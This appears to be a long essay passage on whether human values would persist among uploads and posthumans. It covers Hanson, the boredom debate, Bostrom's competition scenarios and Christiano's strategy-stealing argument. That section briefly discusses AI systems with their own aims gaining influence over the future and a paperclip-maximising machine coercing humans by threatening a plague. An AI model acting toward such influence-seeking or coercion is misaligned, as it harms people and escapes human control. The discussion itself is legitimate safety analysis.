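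In *Two Types of People*, Hanson describes farmers as believing more in good and evil and in powerful gods who enforce social norms. They accept hereditary elites more readily, are less troubled by violence in war or towards slaves, and think nature is there for humans to rule. Foragers are more egalitarian and, in his view, more promiscuous. Hanson thinks people today often act like farmers at work, where they accept rank and obey orders, and like foragers at home.

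The historian Ian Morris similarly argues that values follow from how societies obtain their energy. According to Ranalli's *Fueling Value Change* (2016), Morris holds that tolerance of hierarchy tends to rise when farming replaces foraging and to fall again when societies turn to fossil fuels. This agrees with Hanson. But Morris also thinks that tolerance of violence falls at each stage, so modern people would not be returning to an earlier attitude toward violence. Morris sums up his view as "each age gets the thought it needs". The Humanist's review, *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, warns of a tautology here. If whatever an age thinks counts as what it needs, the phrase cannot help predict what posthumans would value.

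Hanson tested his own version in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026). He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each change as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes the models could classify, 89% in the last century were towards forager ways, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% from 1400 to 1726. The pattern fits his theory, but the models chose the changes as well as scoring them, and may have picked ones that were easy to describe in his terms.

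If Hanson is right, values changed when conditions did, which supports the obsolescence claim. But forager values also survived about ten thousand years, or some 400 generations, in which they were often a hindrance, and they returned once people were rich enough to live by them, which weakens the claim. Hanson's explanation is that DNA makes forager ways feel more natural than farmer ones. Posthumans who could rewrite whatever they had in place of DNA would not have this lasting inclination, so a value they dropped might not come back by itself.

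Hanson doubts that forager or farmer values would suit the distant future. If our descendants still have to compete, he expects neither forager nor farmer behaviour to be anything like the most adaptive for their worlds. But he thinks parts of the farming style could have new uses. Uploads might benefit from stoicism, self-control and self-sacrifice, without the love of land or the sexual monogamy that used to go with them. So whether farmer values would be useless to an upload depends on how one describes them, since love of a particular valley would be useless but putting the group before oneself might be very useful.

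In Lantz's account, Hanson makes the same point about music. A person might not mind losing a song if people still liked hip hop, losing hip hop if people still liked music, or even losing music if people still enjoyed something equally complex, difficult and expressive. Hanson is bothered that no principle settles where to stop. The same value can look obsolete within a generation or useful almost anywhere, depending on how abstractly we describe it.

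### Six values, one at a time

The changed-conditions argument treats human values as a group, but copying and freedom from ageing would affect some of them much more than others.

Curiosity leads people to learn things before they know what the knowledge is for. A child who turns over stones finds out where the scorpions live. A mind that never died would have longer to use each discovery, so learning would be more useful to it. But if minds could copy one another's memories, only one of them would have to make each discovery. A million copies might need only a few investigators, and the rest could do without curiosity. Even the investigators would need to look only into questions whose answers might be useful, so they would have no practical reason to study Etruscan verbs, for example.

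People have relied on friends for food in bad years, nursing when ill and help in fights. An upload with backups would seldom need nursing. It could also copy itself if it wanted an ally, although the copy would bring almost no new knowledge and the two might soon come into conflict over money. Friendship also lets people trust one another when they cannot see into each other's minds. Minds that could inspect each other's programs might get the same assurance in seconds rather than years. They would still gain from dealing with minds unlike their own, but contracts might be enough for that, without friendship.

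Parental love seems likely to lose the most usefulness. Human babies are helpless for years and human parents die, so a family that neglected its children would soon disappear. A mind that copies itself produces an adult that already knows everything the parent knows, and a mind that does not die needs no successor. Parental love would keep its original use only if posthumans also made new minds that had to grow up. But Zeng and colleagues hold that morality began with mammals' care for their offspring and spread from there to mates, kin and groups. If concern for strangers still depends on the same mechanisms, a mind that removed parental love as useless might also damage its kindness. A designer might avoid the problem by building kindness some other way, since a trait can persist without the thing it came from.

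Courage before death would be pointless for beings who could not die, but a mind that need not die of old age can still be deleted. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson suggests that religious uploads might be more willing to accept deletion when someone introduces a more efficient version of them. One of his readers doubted this, because religious people are less accepting of death than the stereotype implies. Even if Hanson is right, this willingness would mainly benefit whoever owned the computers, and the upload might be better off without courage. Copying also changes how much a mind loses when it is deleted. A copy made at noon and deleted at six, while the original carries on, may lose only an afternoon's memories. Whether it needs courage depends on whether it regards the original as itself.

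On fairness, Hanson quotes an account of forager bands in which the weak "combine forces to actively dominate the strong". This works because people are fairly evenly matched. Three weak men with spears can kill a strong one while he sleeps. If one posthuman were a million times more capable than its neighbours, they might be unable to overpower it even as a group, and it would then lose one reason to treat them fairly. Posthumans of similar power would still need a way to divide what they made together. But they could not give everyone an equal share, because a mind could then make a thousand copies of itself and collect a thousand shares. They would need a new rule, and might well argue at length about whether it was fair.

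Young animals practise chasing and fighting through play, at little risk. A mind that could install a skill would not need the practice. However, Hanson notes that people become playful when they feel safe and on good terms with their group, and that they then explore new possibilities and make more varied music and dance. Posthumans with backups might be safer than any human has ever been, so they could have more opportunity to play than humans do, even though they would need it less. Bostrom's imagined 170-year-old, who invents art forms that no unenhanced human could follow, seems to live like this.

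In most of these cases, what stays useful is much narrower than what people care about. Posthumans might need information, reliable partners and a way to divide goods, but they could get all of these without feeling fascination, fondness or indignation at cheats.

### Whether any capable mind would get bored

Some values might be useful to every capable mind, whatever its other aims. If so, posthumans would have them even if nobody passed them on. The best-known dispute about this concerns boredom.

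Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities he would put first. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that losing a single value could ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values except boredom, and so replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time.

Critics reply that such a mind is unlikely to exist. They argue that an agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better ways of getting what it wants, so anything that has to do science or build spaceships must sometimes stop and try something else. On this view, people evolved boredom for this reason, and any competent machine would develop it too, without a programmer having to add it.

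The critics are right that a competent agent would explore, but it might not explore for long. Suppose a machine mines ore and will run for 1,000 days. Its present site yields 10 tonnes a day. Testing a new site takes a day, during which the machine digs nothing. One new site in ten yields 12 tonnes a day, the most any site can yield, and the others are no better than the present one. With *n* days left, a test loses 10 tonnes and gains an expected 0.1 × 2 × (*n* − 1) tonnes, so testing raises expected output as long as more than 51 days remain.

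The machine therefore explores first. On average, it finds a 12-tonne site on its tenth test and digs there for the remaining 990 days. If it ran for a million days, it would still need only about ten tests, so exploring would take up 0.001% of its time instead of 1%. A longer life doesn't make more variety useful to this machine.

Yudkowsky's reply to the critics has the same form. He considers a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It would spend some resources looking for better methods, but as the search yielded less, it would spend more time repeating the best method it had found. It would not be bored, because repetition would be the most efficient thing to do. People are different because they want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. This desire may have evolved because it made people explore, but they now have it whether or not exploring is useful, just as they enjoy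 sex when they use birth control.

He also specifies the kind of novelty that people want. They get bored with playing the same level of a video game for ever, even if the pixels change colour, but not with breathing or the general process of learning from evidence, though both are endlessly repetitive. Between these extremes, they want activities that teach them something new. An agent that explored only as a means to other goals would have no reason to care about this middle range in particular.

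The critics can answer that the real world keeps changing, unlike the mining example. If every site ran out after 100 days, the machine would have to keep looking for new ones, and it would behave more like a restless human. But it would still try only new things that might produce ore, and would never want to hear a different song. So Yudkowsky's distinction still holds, although the difference in behaviour may be smaller in a changing world than his paperclip example suggests.

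Hanson raised a different doubt in a comment on the essay, asking whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to go on winning in the same way year after year, and that they want a new car or a promotion for the status rather than for what they would learn. Another reader pointed to people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still enjoy it. These objections make it less clear that all humans share the value Yudkowsky describes, but they don't support the claim that every capable mind would share it.

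The distinction between exploring as a means to other ends and wanting novelty for its own sake counts against both sides of the larger debate. People cannot rely on posthumans to reinvent human values just because those values were once useful. But if people want novelty for its own sake, an upload that also wants it will still have its reason to after exploration stops being useful.

### People and insects

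A last argument is that posthumans might find human values too trivial to bother with if they were as far above humans as humans are above insects or bacteria. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom makes a milder comparison, suggesting that the human brain may keep people from reaching whole levels of understanding, as a chimpanzee's brain does for chimpanzees. Eugene Leitl (1998), on the Extropians' list, defended the possibility of a much larger gap. Insects perceive vastly more than viroids, which are infectious scraps of genetic material simpler than any virus, and he thought it presumptuous to rule out similar increases that would take other minds far beyond humans.

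Leitl was writing in a discussion started by Hal Finney (not the Glen Finney who distinguished *Homo sapiens* from humanity). Finney's message, reprinted in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), answers the claim that people could no more understand posthumans than insects can understand people. He replied that insects probably don't understand anything, and may be more like industrial robots, so their failure to understand people in particular proves little. A fair comparison would look at how well insects do whatever they can do that is closest to understanding.

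Insects behave as if they had a simple model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, rests when it needs to and flees from large animals. Finney thought this model worked fairly well for humans, at the level of detail it contains. A butterfly is right to flee from people because some of those who approach it do want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans very successfully without any idea of what a human is. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their mental lives.

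Finney's reply is about prediction, but something similar holds for values. Heylighen describes how a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer or poison stronger. People are far more intelligent than bacteria, but they still seek food and avoid poison because their bodies need food and poison can kill them. Greater intelligence did not make these preferences useless. A mind that ran on electricity would have no use for food, but that would be because its conditions had changed, and the same would be true of a stupid machine.

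Gerhard Kessell-Haak (1998) replied to Finney that chimpanzees make a better comparison than insects. Chimpanzees have complex social lives, a simple sense of self and some ability to communicate and to count. Humans kept these abilities and developed them much further, and he expected enhanced humans to do the same. He left superintelligences out of this prediction. His comparison seems better for an upload that improves itself by stages, because the upload would begin with human abilities and values. A machine designed from scratch might have no more in common with people than people have with ants.

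Hanson found another part of the insect analogy more disturbing. People have little use for ants and often kill them, and he thought this was because nobody can ask an ant for anything. If people could offer ants a cup of syrup for picking up the dust inside a chalk line, people would love ants. Humans can understand requests, so posthumans who had no use for them would more likely have found that humans could not do the work, or could not do it as cheaply as something else. Humans would then be useless as workers, but their values would not necessarily be useless to them, since a clerk who loses her job has as much reason as before to love her children. In 1998, Yudkowsky thought there were excellent arguments on both sides of whether superintelligences would consider humans valuable, and that the arguments changed from month to month.

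Human values might give no clear answer about many of the things that posthumans could do. Conitzer illustrates this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans who serve ants according to the ants' own ideas of what matters. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they set up vast anteater farms and release the animals beside the nests to spear them. In another, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and has engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light. The ants' concepts are too limited to be much use in judging either plan.

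Even so, the ants' concepts would not be useless in Conitzer's stories. Several of the colonies collapse from a fungus the ants cannot comprehend, sometimes because the humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants would recognise. The ants could not have judged whether an antifungal drug was worth using, but a colony full of dead ants would be a failure by any standard they could have.

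## Whether competition would remove values that do not pay

A value that is no longer useful can last indefinitely if it doesn't put its holders at a disadvantage. Suppose an upload likes to name its backup copies after rivers. The habit isn't useful, but dropping it would save only a moment's thought. Selection removes a value only if some minds hold it and others don't, if their copies or successors tend to inherit the difference, and if the minds that hold it end up with fewer resources or fewer copies. The disadvantage usually comes from acting on the value, as when a love of opera leads someone to build an opera house, because storing the value itself takes very little memory.

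Copying errors could also gradually remove a value that made no difference to survival. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, expects that advanced minds could prevent this, since an upload could check a copy against the original several times before running it. He thinks competition would be much harder to resist.

### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led from microbes to modern prosperity and so will probably keep leading somewhere good. He replies that much of this progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before intelligent life evolved, people on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of success. Even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, the next stage could be bad. He doesn't predict that it will be,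 but he describes two ways minds could keep becoming more capable while everything people care about disappeared.

In the first scenario, uploads learn to separate their minds into modules and connect them with modules from other people. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. An upload can then rent arithmetic from a specialist firm whenever it does its accounts. It hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

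Moravec's upload also bought programs to replace its innermost processes, but Bostrom asks whether anyone conscious would be left at the end. A multinational company is very complex, yet most people assume that it feels nothing beyond what its staff feel, and they would close it without regret if it did nobody any good. A whole civilisation might come to consist of such structures, and it could be far richer and cleverer than ours with no one there to benefit. In his view, the catastrophe would be that none of the machines was conscious, not that they had replaced biological humans.

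This scenario might not happen if the parts of a mind must fit together so closely that modules from different people would never work well together. Whole minds of roughly human complexity might then remain the most efficient. Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on that. Human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains.

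In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything that makes life worth living, including humour, love, games, dancing and parenting. The fittest workers might be those who did nothing but repetitive drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". A designer could make them enjoy the work, which would satisfy someone who cares only about happiness, but someone who also cares what people are happy about would still think that much had been lost.

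### Why people can afford useless values now

These scenarios seem far-fetched partly because people today do so many things that don't help them reproduce. Bostrom's explanation is that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning their desires evolved under older conditions and no longer maximise their number of descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever they let him, but few men want to. Most couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support.

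If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, selection would probably close this gap. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or a horror of contraception, or a culture of large families might spread first. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and averaged nine children per woman.

Humans reproduce slowly and have only a weak interest in having more children, which has also allowed economies to grow faster than populations and average incomes to rise. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double in days. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Moving into space would not help for long. Even if colonists travelled at the speed of light, the resources they reached each year would grow only with the square of the time elapsed, while the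 population could grow exponentially. Unless something limited copying, incomes would fall until hardly anyone could afford another copy, and uploads living at that level would have little left to spend on pursuits such as opera.

Assadi gives another reason not to rely on modern experience in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Technology has changed so quickly in recent centuries that selection has not had time to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage. If technology stopped advancing, the same practices would stay advantageous long enough to take over.

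Assadi thinks something like this happened with farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Most people would probably not have chosen the change, since early farmers were less well nourished than foragers and had more diseases, but nobody could choose. But if Hanson is right that forager attitudes later came back, values that lose a competition can return.

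### Whether art could survive as advertising

People danced and told stories long before the present period of weaker competition, so art may have helped them survive and reproduce. Bostrom considers the theory that such behaviour is a costly signal. Only a fit peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so peahens do well to prefer one. A good joke may likewise reveal a quick mind, which others cannot observe directly. If posthumans also had to prove their hidden qualities, competition might preserve art and play, and perhaps even consciousness.

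He doubts that anyone should rely on this. Many displays serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Posthumans may also have easier ways to prove themselves. Lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its abilities without any performance. Elaborate displays are also not always worth having, and future ones might be unpleasant. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth, and young men sometimes prove their courage in gang fights.

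Auditing works best for simple facts such as wealth. An auditor might have to ask a mind to invent something to certify that it was inventive, so a kind of art could survive as part of the test. But a mind could take the test once and show everybody the certificate. The examiners would also choose the test for its accuracy, whether or not anyone enjoyed the results.

### How a small disadvantage adds up

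Lineages that keep useless values could lose their property and die out. They could also keep all of it, and even grow, while making up a shrinking share of the whole. Bostrom counts both as being outcompeted.

Suppose two lineages of uploads start out equal. One puts everything it can into growth and grows at 2.0% a year. The other devotes a little of its resources to opera and grows at 1.9%. If both grow continuously, the ratio of the first to the second after *t* years is e^(0.001*t*). It reaches 10 to 1 after about 2,300 years and 1,000 to 1 after about 6,900.

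| Years | Growth of the faster lineage | Ratio of faster to slower | Slower lineage's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 10⁵-fold | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 1,150 | 10¹⁰-fold | 3.2 to 1 | 24% |
| 2,300 | 10²⁰-fold | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 6,900 | 10⁶⁰-fold | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |

The amount of growth matters more than the number of years. If the faster lineage doubled every week and the slower one had the same proportional handicap, the ratio would reach 10 to 1 in about fifteen months, but the lineages would run out of material sooner. Suppose the faster one began with a tonne of computers. By the time the ratio reached 10 to 1, it would have 10²⁰ tonnes, about a sixtieth of the mass of the Earth. To reach 1,000 to 1 it would need 10⁶⁰ tonnes, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁵⁰ tonnes of ordinary matter. Both lineages could also grow by using matter more efficiently, but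 presumably not for ever.

A handicap this small could therefore make the opera lovers a minority, but growth would probably stop before the ratio reached 1,000 to 1. If a lineage gave up half its growth for opera, and so grew at only 1.0%, the ratio would be ten billion to one by the time the faster lineage had its 10²⁰ tonnes.

After 2,300 years, the opera lovers whose wealth grew at 1.9% a year have lost nothing and are about 10¹⁹ times as rich as when they began, so they could put on far more opera than before. Bostrom would still call the result a disaster, because the other lineage has used up resources that could have gone to better purposes. But the preservation claim would be true of the opera lovers, and it would be odd to say that human values had died out because someone else owned most of the universe.

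### Growing first and spending later

The opera lovers could match the other lineage's growth by building only computers and spacecraft, and put off their first performance until there was nothing left to claim. If both lineages grow at 2.0%, the opera lovers finish with half of everything instead of a tenth or less. Assadi describes groups that compete hard in the short run and turn to their own values once they are safe from rivals, and traces arguments of this kind back to 2012.

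Space colonisation is the easiest case for keeping values that give no competitive advantage. If one civilisation wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people and its neighbour wanted only to spread, both would send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. A probe needs engines, fuel, shielding, a factory and a large store of technical knowledge, so an added instruction to create happy people on arrival would weigh almost nothing. If it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years, and accidents along the way would make more difference than that. Because the universe is expanding, most galaxies are already too far away for any probe to reach, so the race would end before the delay could matter.

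The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a more general version in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose an AI with its own aims controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Whatever the AI does to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with equal resources could do something similar, and decide later how to use that influence. If the humans divided into 99 such groups, each group should do as well as the AI on average, so humans should end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano treats this as a plausible starting point and lists eleven ways it could fail.

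Patience would preserve the first civilisation's value, but for billions of years its probes would behave just like its neighbour's, and an observer could not tell which of them cared about happy people. The first civilisation's probes would still have adopted the value in the full sense, because they would be working towards it. But a probe might come to want growth for its own sake, just as a person who saves for a house can turn into a miser. It would then have no reason to stop pursuing growth when the time came to act on the original value.

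### Strategies that some agents cannot copy

Copying works well against rivals who want resources in order to do something with them. A machine that wants paperclips, for example, has to save some metal to make them. If it raced the opera lovers across space, both sides might burn whole galaxies as fuel to arrive slightly sooner, and both would gain by agreeing to slow down.

A rival that wanted only to expand and consume would have no reason to agree. Some writers call such value systems "locust-like". Locusts would burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster, because they have no other use for it. The opera lovers could do the same and have nothing left for opera, or they could save the galaxy and reach the next one after the locusts. How much they lost would depend on the physics of space travel. If extra fuel soon stopped adding much to a probe's speed, burning galaxies would give the locusts very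 little advantage.

A universe of locusts might not be entirely bleak. They would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and deal with rivals, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious. The same possibility makes it less likely that the outsourcers would be mindless. It is harder to see why locusts would have friendship or beauty, except where these helped them expand.

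Other agents have handicaps that patience cannot remove. One that refuses to lie, steal or make its workers suffer cannot copy a strategy that relies on doing so. Humans are also fragile. As paulfchristiano points out, a machine that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not make the same threat in return. Someone with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy the world unless they got half of it. The holders of the other 99% could not gain by copying this, since they would be threatening to destroy what they wanted to keep.

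People also want things now. Suppose the machine with 1% of resources devotes all of them to the distant future, while humans, who hold the other 99%, devote only a tenth of theirs. The machine then supplies 1 of every 10.9 units devoted to the distant future, and might end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. The majority could recover some of that influence by taxing those who save, but only if it could enforce the tax.

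paulfchristiano worries most that people may be unable to give very capable machines the aims they intend. If every such machine ended up with the aim of making paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy, but only for people who wanted paperclips.

### The cost of faithful successors

The opera lovers' plan also requires that whoever is in charge at the end still loves opera. An agent that competes for billions of years will redesign itself many times and send out many successors. If it wants them all to share its values, it has to test each new design, supervise distant copies and reject improvements it cannot understand. An agent that cares only that its successors are powerful can skip most of this work.

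Suppose such precautions take up a tenth of the effort that would otherwise go into growth. If a careless lineage grows at 2.0% a year, a careful one grows at 1.8%, and after about 1,150 years the careless lineage is ten times as large. Exact copying does not remove the need for these precautions, because the hard part is changing a mind without changing what it wants. Bostrom suggests that an upload could give trusted agents, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse any modification that its earlier self would have rejected. This might work, but the upload would have to wait for their decision while its rivals went ahead.

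Carelessness also has disadvantages. A lineage that did not check its successors could end up competing with them, as some countries ended up fighting colonies they had founded. Its descendants might also want so many different things that it would hardly make sense to say its values had won. Selection would therefore probably favour some precautions, but fewer than the opera lovers would need to be sure that opera survived. Carelessness should be most advantageous while there is plenty of unclaimed territory or a new kind of mind to try out, because the first to move then gains the most. Once everything has an owner, speed matters less, so a lineage loses less by taking the time to check.

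### Whether competition would make similar values again

Competition produced human values, so perhaps it would produce something like them again. It can also sustain variety. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet the ocean contains many species of them. When one species becomes very common, other organisms gain by exploiting its weaknesses, and rarer species with different weaknesses do better. Competition also rewards cooperation, because a group that works together can usually beat the same number of individuals working alone. Such a group lasts only if it can discourage cheats, and loyalty, honour and kindness may have spread because they helped groups do this. Posthumans who faced similar problems might develop similar values.

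This is most likely among minds of roughly equal power that cannot predict every consequence of their actions. A rule against stealing saves people from calculating each time whether a theft would benefit them. A mind that could calculate this instantly would not need the rule, and it might steal on the rare occasions when it was sure to gain. Minds that could merge might not need to trade with or trust one another. Kindness that evolved among equals may also not extend to weaker minds. Humans cooperate with each other far better than any other large animal does, but they show little kindness to the chickens they farm.

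Competition might also reproduce the behaviour without the value. A shopkeeper may be charming to customers because it increases sales, and stop when the shop closes. If posthumans cooperated only while it benefited them, they could have contracts, alliances and excellent reputations without any friendship. Most people who hope friendship will survive want more than this kind of cooperation.

Competition has produced not only the shopkeeper but also people who love their friends and would stand by them at a loss, possibly because such people made more reliable partners than those who were always calculating. The same could happen among minds that can inspect one another, because they could tell Omohundro's sincere promise-keepers from pretenders. This gives some reason to expect real loyalty among posthumans, though perhaps only towards partners worth having. The argument doesn't extend to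 values that don't make someone a more reliable partner, such as a love of opera.

### World government, treaties and defence

If competition did threaten what people care about, Bostrom thinks that trying to prevent ruthlessly competitive minds from arising would fail. Even if every copy of a mind were perfect, enhancement, new combinations of modules or mere experience might make one ruthless, and some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to have more copies of themselves. Preventing every case might require banning all experimentation, and he would not want to live in such a world.

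His alternative is to change what pays: a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept their friendships and pastimes, so that these minds remained competitive in at least part of the economy. The government would not have to get rid of other kinds of mind, which might do useful work and make everybody richer.

People who value such minds could instead pay for them privately, but Bostrom doubts this would be enough. The more productive minds might rob the others, or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. The opera lovers might slowly lose members if some of their descendants became pure growth-seekers and few came back. And if a million people want opera to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

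A single country that imposed the tax would fall behind countries that didn't. It might even abandon its opera houses early, expecting to fall behind. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution for long. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. To govern distant colonies, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. He admits that a singleton might also make oppression global and permanent.

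Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might turn out well or badly. A world government could prevent it, as could strong coordination between separate powers or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

Assadi's example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, the fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside police. Rival powers might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the other's engineers. That trust could be abused. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking nuclear warhead inspection software that would secretly accept fakes. Bostrom would count a sufficiently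 stable alliance as a singleton, so he and Assadi disagree less about coordination than their terms suggest. Defence is a more important addition than coordination. Some Andaman Islanders, for example, went on living as foragers because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Assadi assumes that competition would decide the future if all three safeguards were missing, and so derives a minimum probability:

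P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who put these at 50%, 60% and 50% would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at 15% or more. Three equal figures would each have to be about 21% or less to bring the minimum below 1%. The result is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi also allows for the chance that humans die out or lose control to machines first, which would lower the overall probability.

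Strong defence matters because it leaves people more resources to spend on what they value. Suppose the opera lovers own 100 units of resources, and the neighbouring locusts also own 100 and are willing to spend them all on an attack. If each unit of defence stops one unit of attack, the opera lovers have to spend everything on defence. If it stops 20, they need 5 units for defence and can spend the other 95 on opera.

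Defence protects only what the opera lovers already own. If the locusts were still free to claim everything else, the opera lovers would have to keep up with them or accept a shrinking share. If enough powers agreed in advance on how to divide the unclaimed galaxies, and could make the locusts comply, the opera lovers could grow as slowly as they liked and start building the opera house immediately.

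## What could be recovered from human books and brains

Posthumans who had given up human values, or had never held them, might still be able to look them up. Moravec thought very little has to be lost when machines take over from people. He suggested that our artificial offspring could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even the detailed workings of individual minds.

Moravec was comparing this with ordinary death. Genes usually survive in a person's children and relatives, but he wrote in *Mind Children* that "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". A woman who has spent sixty years learning to judge horses passes half her genes to each child, but her judgement is lost when she dies unless she has taught someone. In his interview with Platt, Moravec said that robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect the people who came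 before them.

The claim needs four premises:

1. Whatever is worth having about humans leaves a physical record, in books, brains or other traces.
2. Posthumans could read the record.
3. They could store it cheaply.
4. Some of them would want to.

### Room for everyone who has ever lived

The premise about storage is the easiest to defend. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec estimates that fewer than 10¹⁵ bits would encode the equivalent of a human brain. He allows a thousand times as much, or 10¹⁸ bits, for a person with a body and immediate surroundings. He puts the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10⁵⁶, so the whole system would hold 10⁵⁴ bits if every 100 atoms stored one bit.

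About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Recording all of them with their surroundings would take 10²⁹ bits, or one part in 10²⁵ of the total.

| What posthumans store | Bits | Share of the solar system's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One brain | 10¹⁵ | 1 part in 10³⁹ |
| One person with body and surroundings | 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 10³⁶ |
| A city of a million people | 10²⁴ | 1 part in 10³⁰ |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 10²⁹ | 1 part in 10²⁵ |

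If the storage were made of carbon, the record of everyone who has ever lived would weigh about 200 tonnes.

Moravec's figure for the brain may be too low. Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*, reports that the human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Moravec's 10¹⁵ bits would therefore allow only ten bits per synapse and none for the rest of the cell. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a microscope scan of a whole human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. That is roughly 2 × 10²² bits, twenty million times Moravec's figure, and would fill about 70 to 90 million present-day 30-terabyte hard drives.

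Most of those bits would be pictures that nobody needed after tracing the neurons in them. But even keeping a full set of pictures for everyone who has ever lived would use only about one part in 5 × 10²⁰ of the solar system. A lineage that kept such an archive would hardly be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't.

Even with plentiful storage, posthumans could not preserve information that has already been lost. More than nine-tenths of the people who have ever lived are dead, and nearly all their brains have decayed. Posthumans could set aside 10¹⁸ bits for a Bronze Age shepherd but would have nothing to put in them. They might also have a perfect copy of something they could not interpret, or have room to store something but no interest in doing so.

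### What books leave out

Some ideas can be written down in full. A proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is as valid now as when its author was alive. Widely shared values also leave a lot of evidence. Anyone who read enough letters, novels and court records could work out that people loved their children and hated being laughed at, even if half the documents were false.

Skills are much harder to get from books. A recipe may say to knead the dough until it feels right, which helps only a cook who already knows how it should feel. Moravec met this problem as a roboticist. By 1994, his university had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could see and pick up the pieces as well as an average person. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec explains that people rarely notice how skilled they are at seeing and moving because everyone else can do it too.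 His *The Universal Robot* (1991) gives other examples of instinctive knowledge, such as how hard to throw a stone and whether an animal is a threat. People seldom write these things down because almost every reader already knows them.

Books may still imply more than their authors meant to explain. In 1995, Platt described everyday knowledge as the hardest problem in artificial intelligence, because a machine would have to be told or derive each fact, such as why people wear raincoats or that they turn a door handle before pushing. Today's language models have learned many such facts from text. Posthumans with bodies could also learn to throw stones by practicing.

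Posthumans could not rediscover a particular people's wedding dances without a record of them, since many other dances would be just as possible. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and for most of that time most people could not write. When the last speaker of an unwritten language dies, its jokes are lost too. The records that exist tend to leave out ordinary experience. A tax roll might show that a weaver owned a cow in 1350, but not what she thought about while she wove.

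Personal documents are also a poor guide to what someone privately wanted. The New Atlantis, a journal that has criticised Moravec's ideas, points out that emails show only what their author wanted others to read, and that a cinema ticket doesn't show why its owner went or whether they liked the film.

Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if somebody asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. They call such a model a simulation because it reproduces a person's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. An emulation would reproduce those processes too, so it would either find the memory or report that it had none.

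If the diarist wrote 1,000 words a day for sixty years, the diary would contain about 22 million words, or roughly a billion bits. That is a millionth of Moravec's figure for a brain. The comparison overstates the loss, since much of what a brain stores is presumably common to all humans or makes no difference to how anyone thinks. Posthumans who had studied other people could fill in a great deal. They would have the most trouble recovering whatever was peculiar to the diarist and never written down.

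### What a brain scan would add

A scan of the diarist's brain might contain the childhood memory, her feel for dough and her fondness for a neighbour she always claimed to dislike. A scan of someone who spoke an unwritten language might preserve that language, if it were made in time. Moravec imagined a surgeon reading a patient's brain while the patient was awake, but researchers who map brains in this much detail work on dead tissue.

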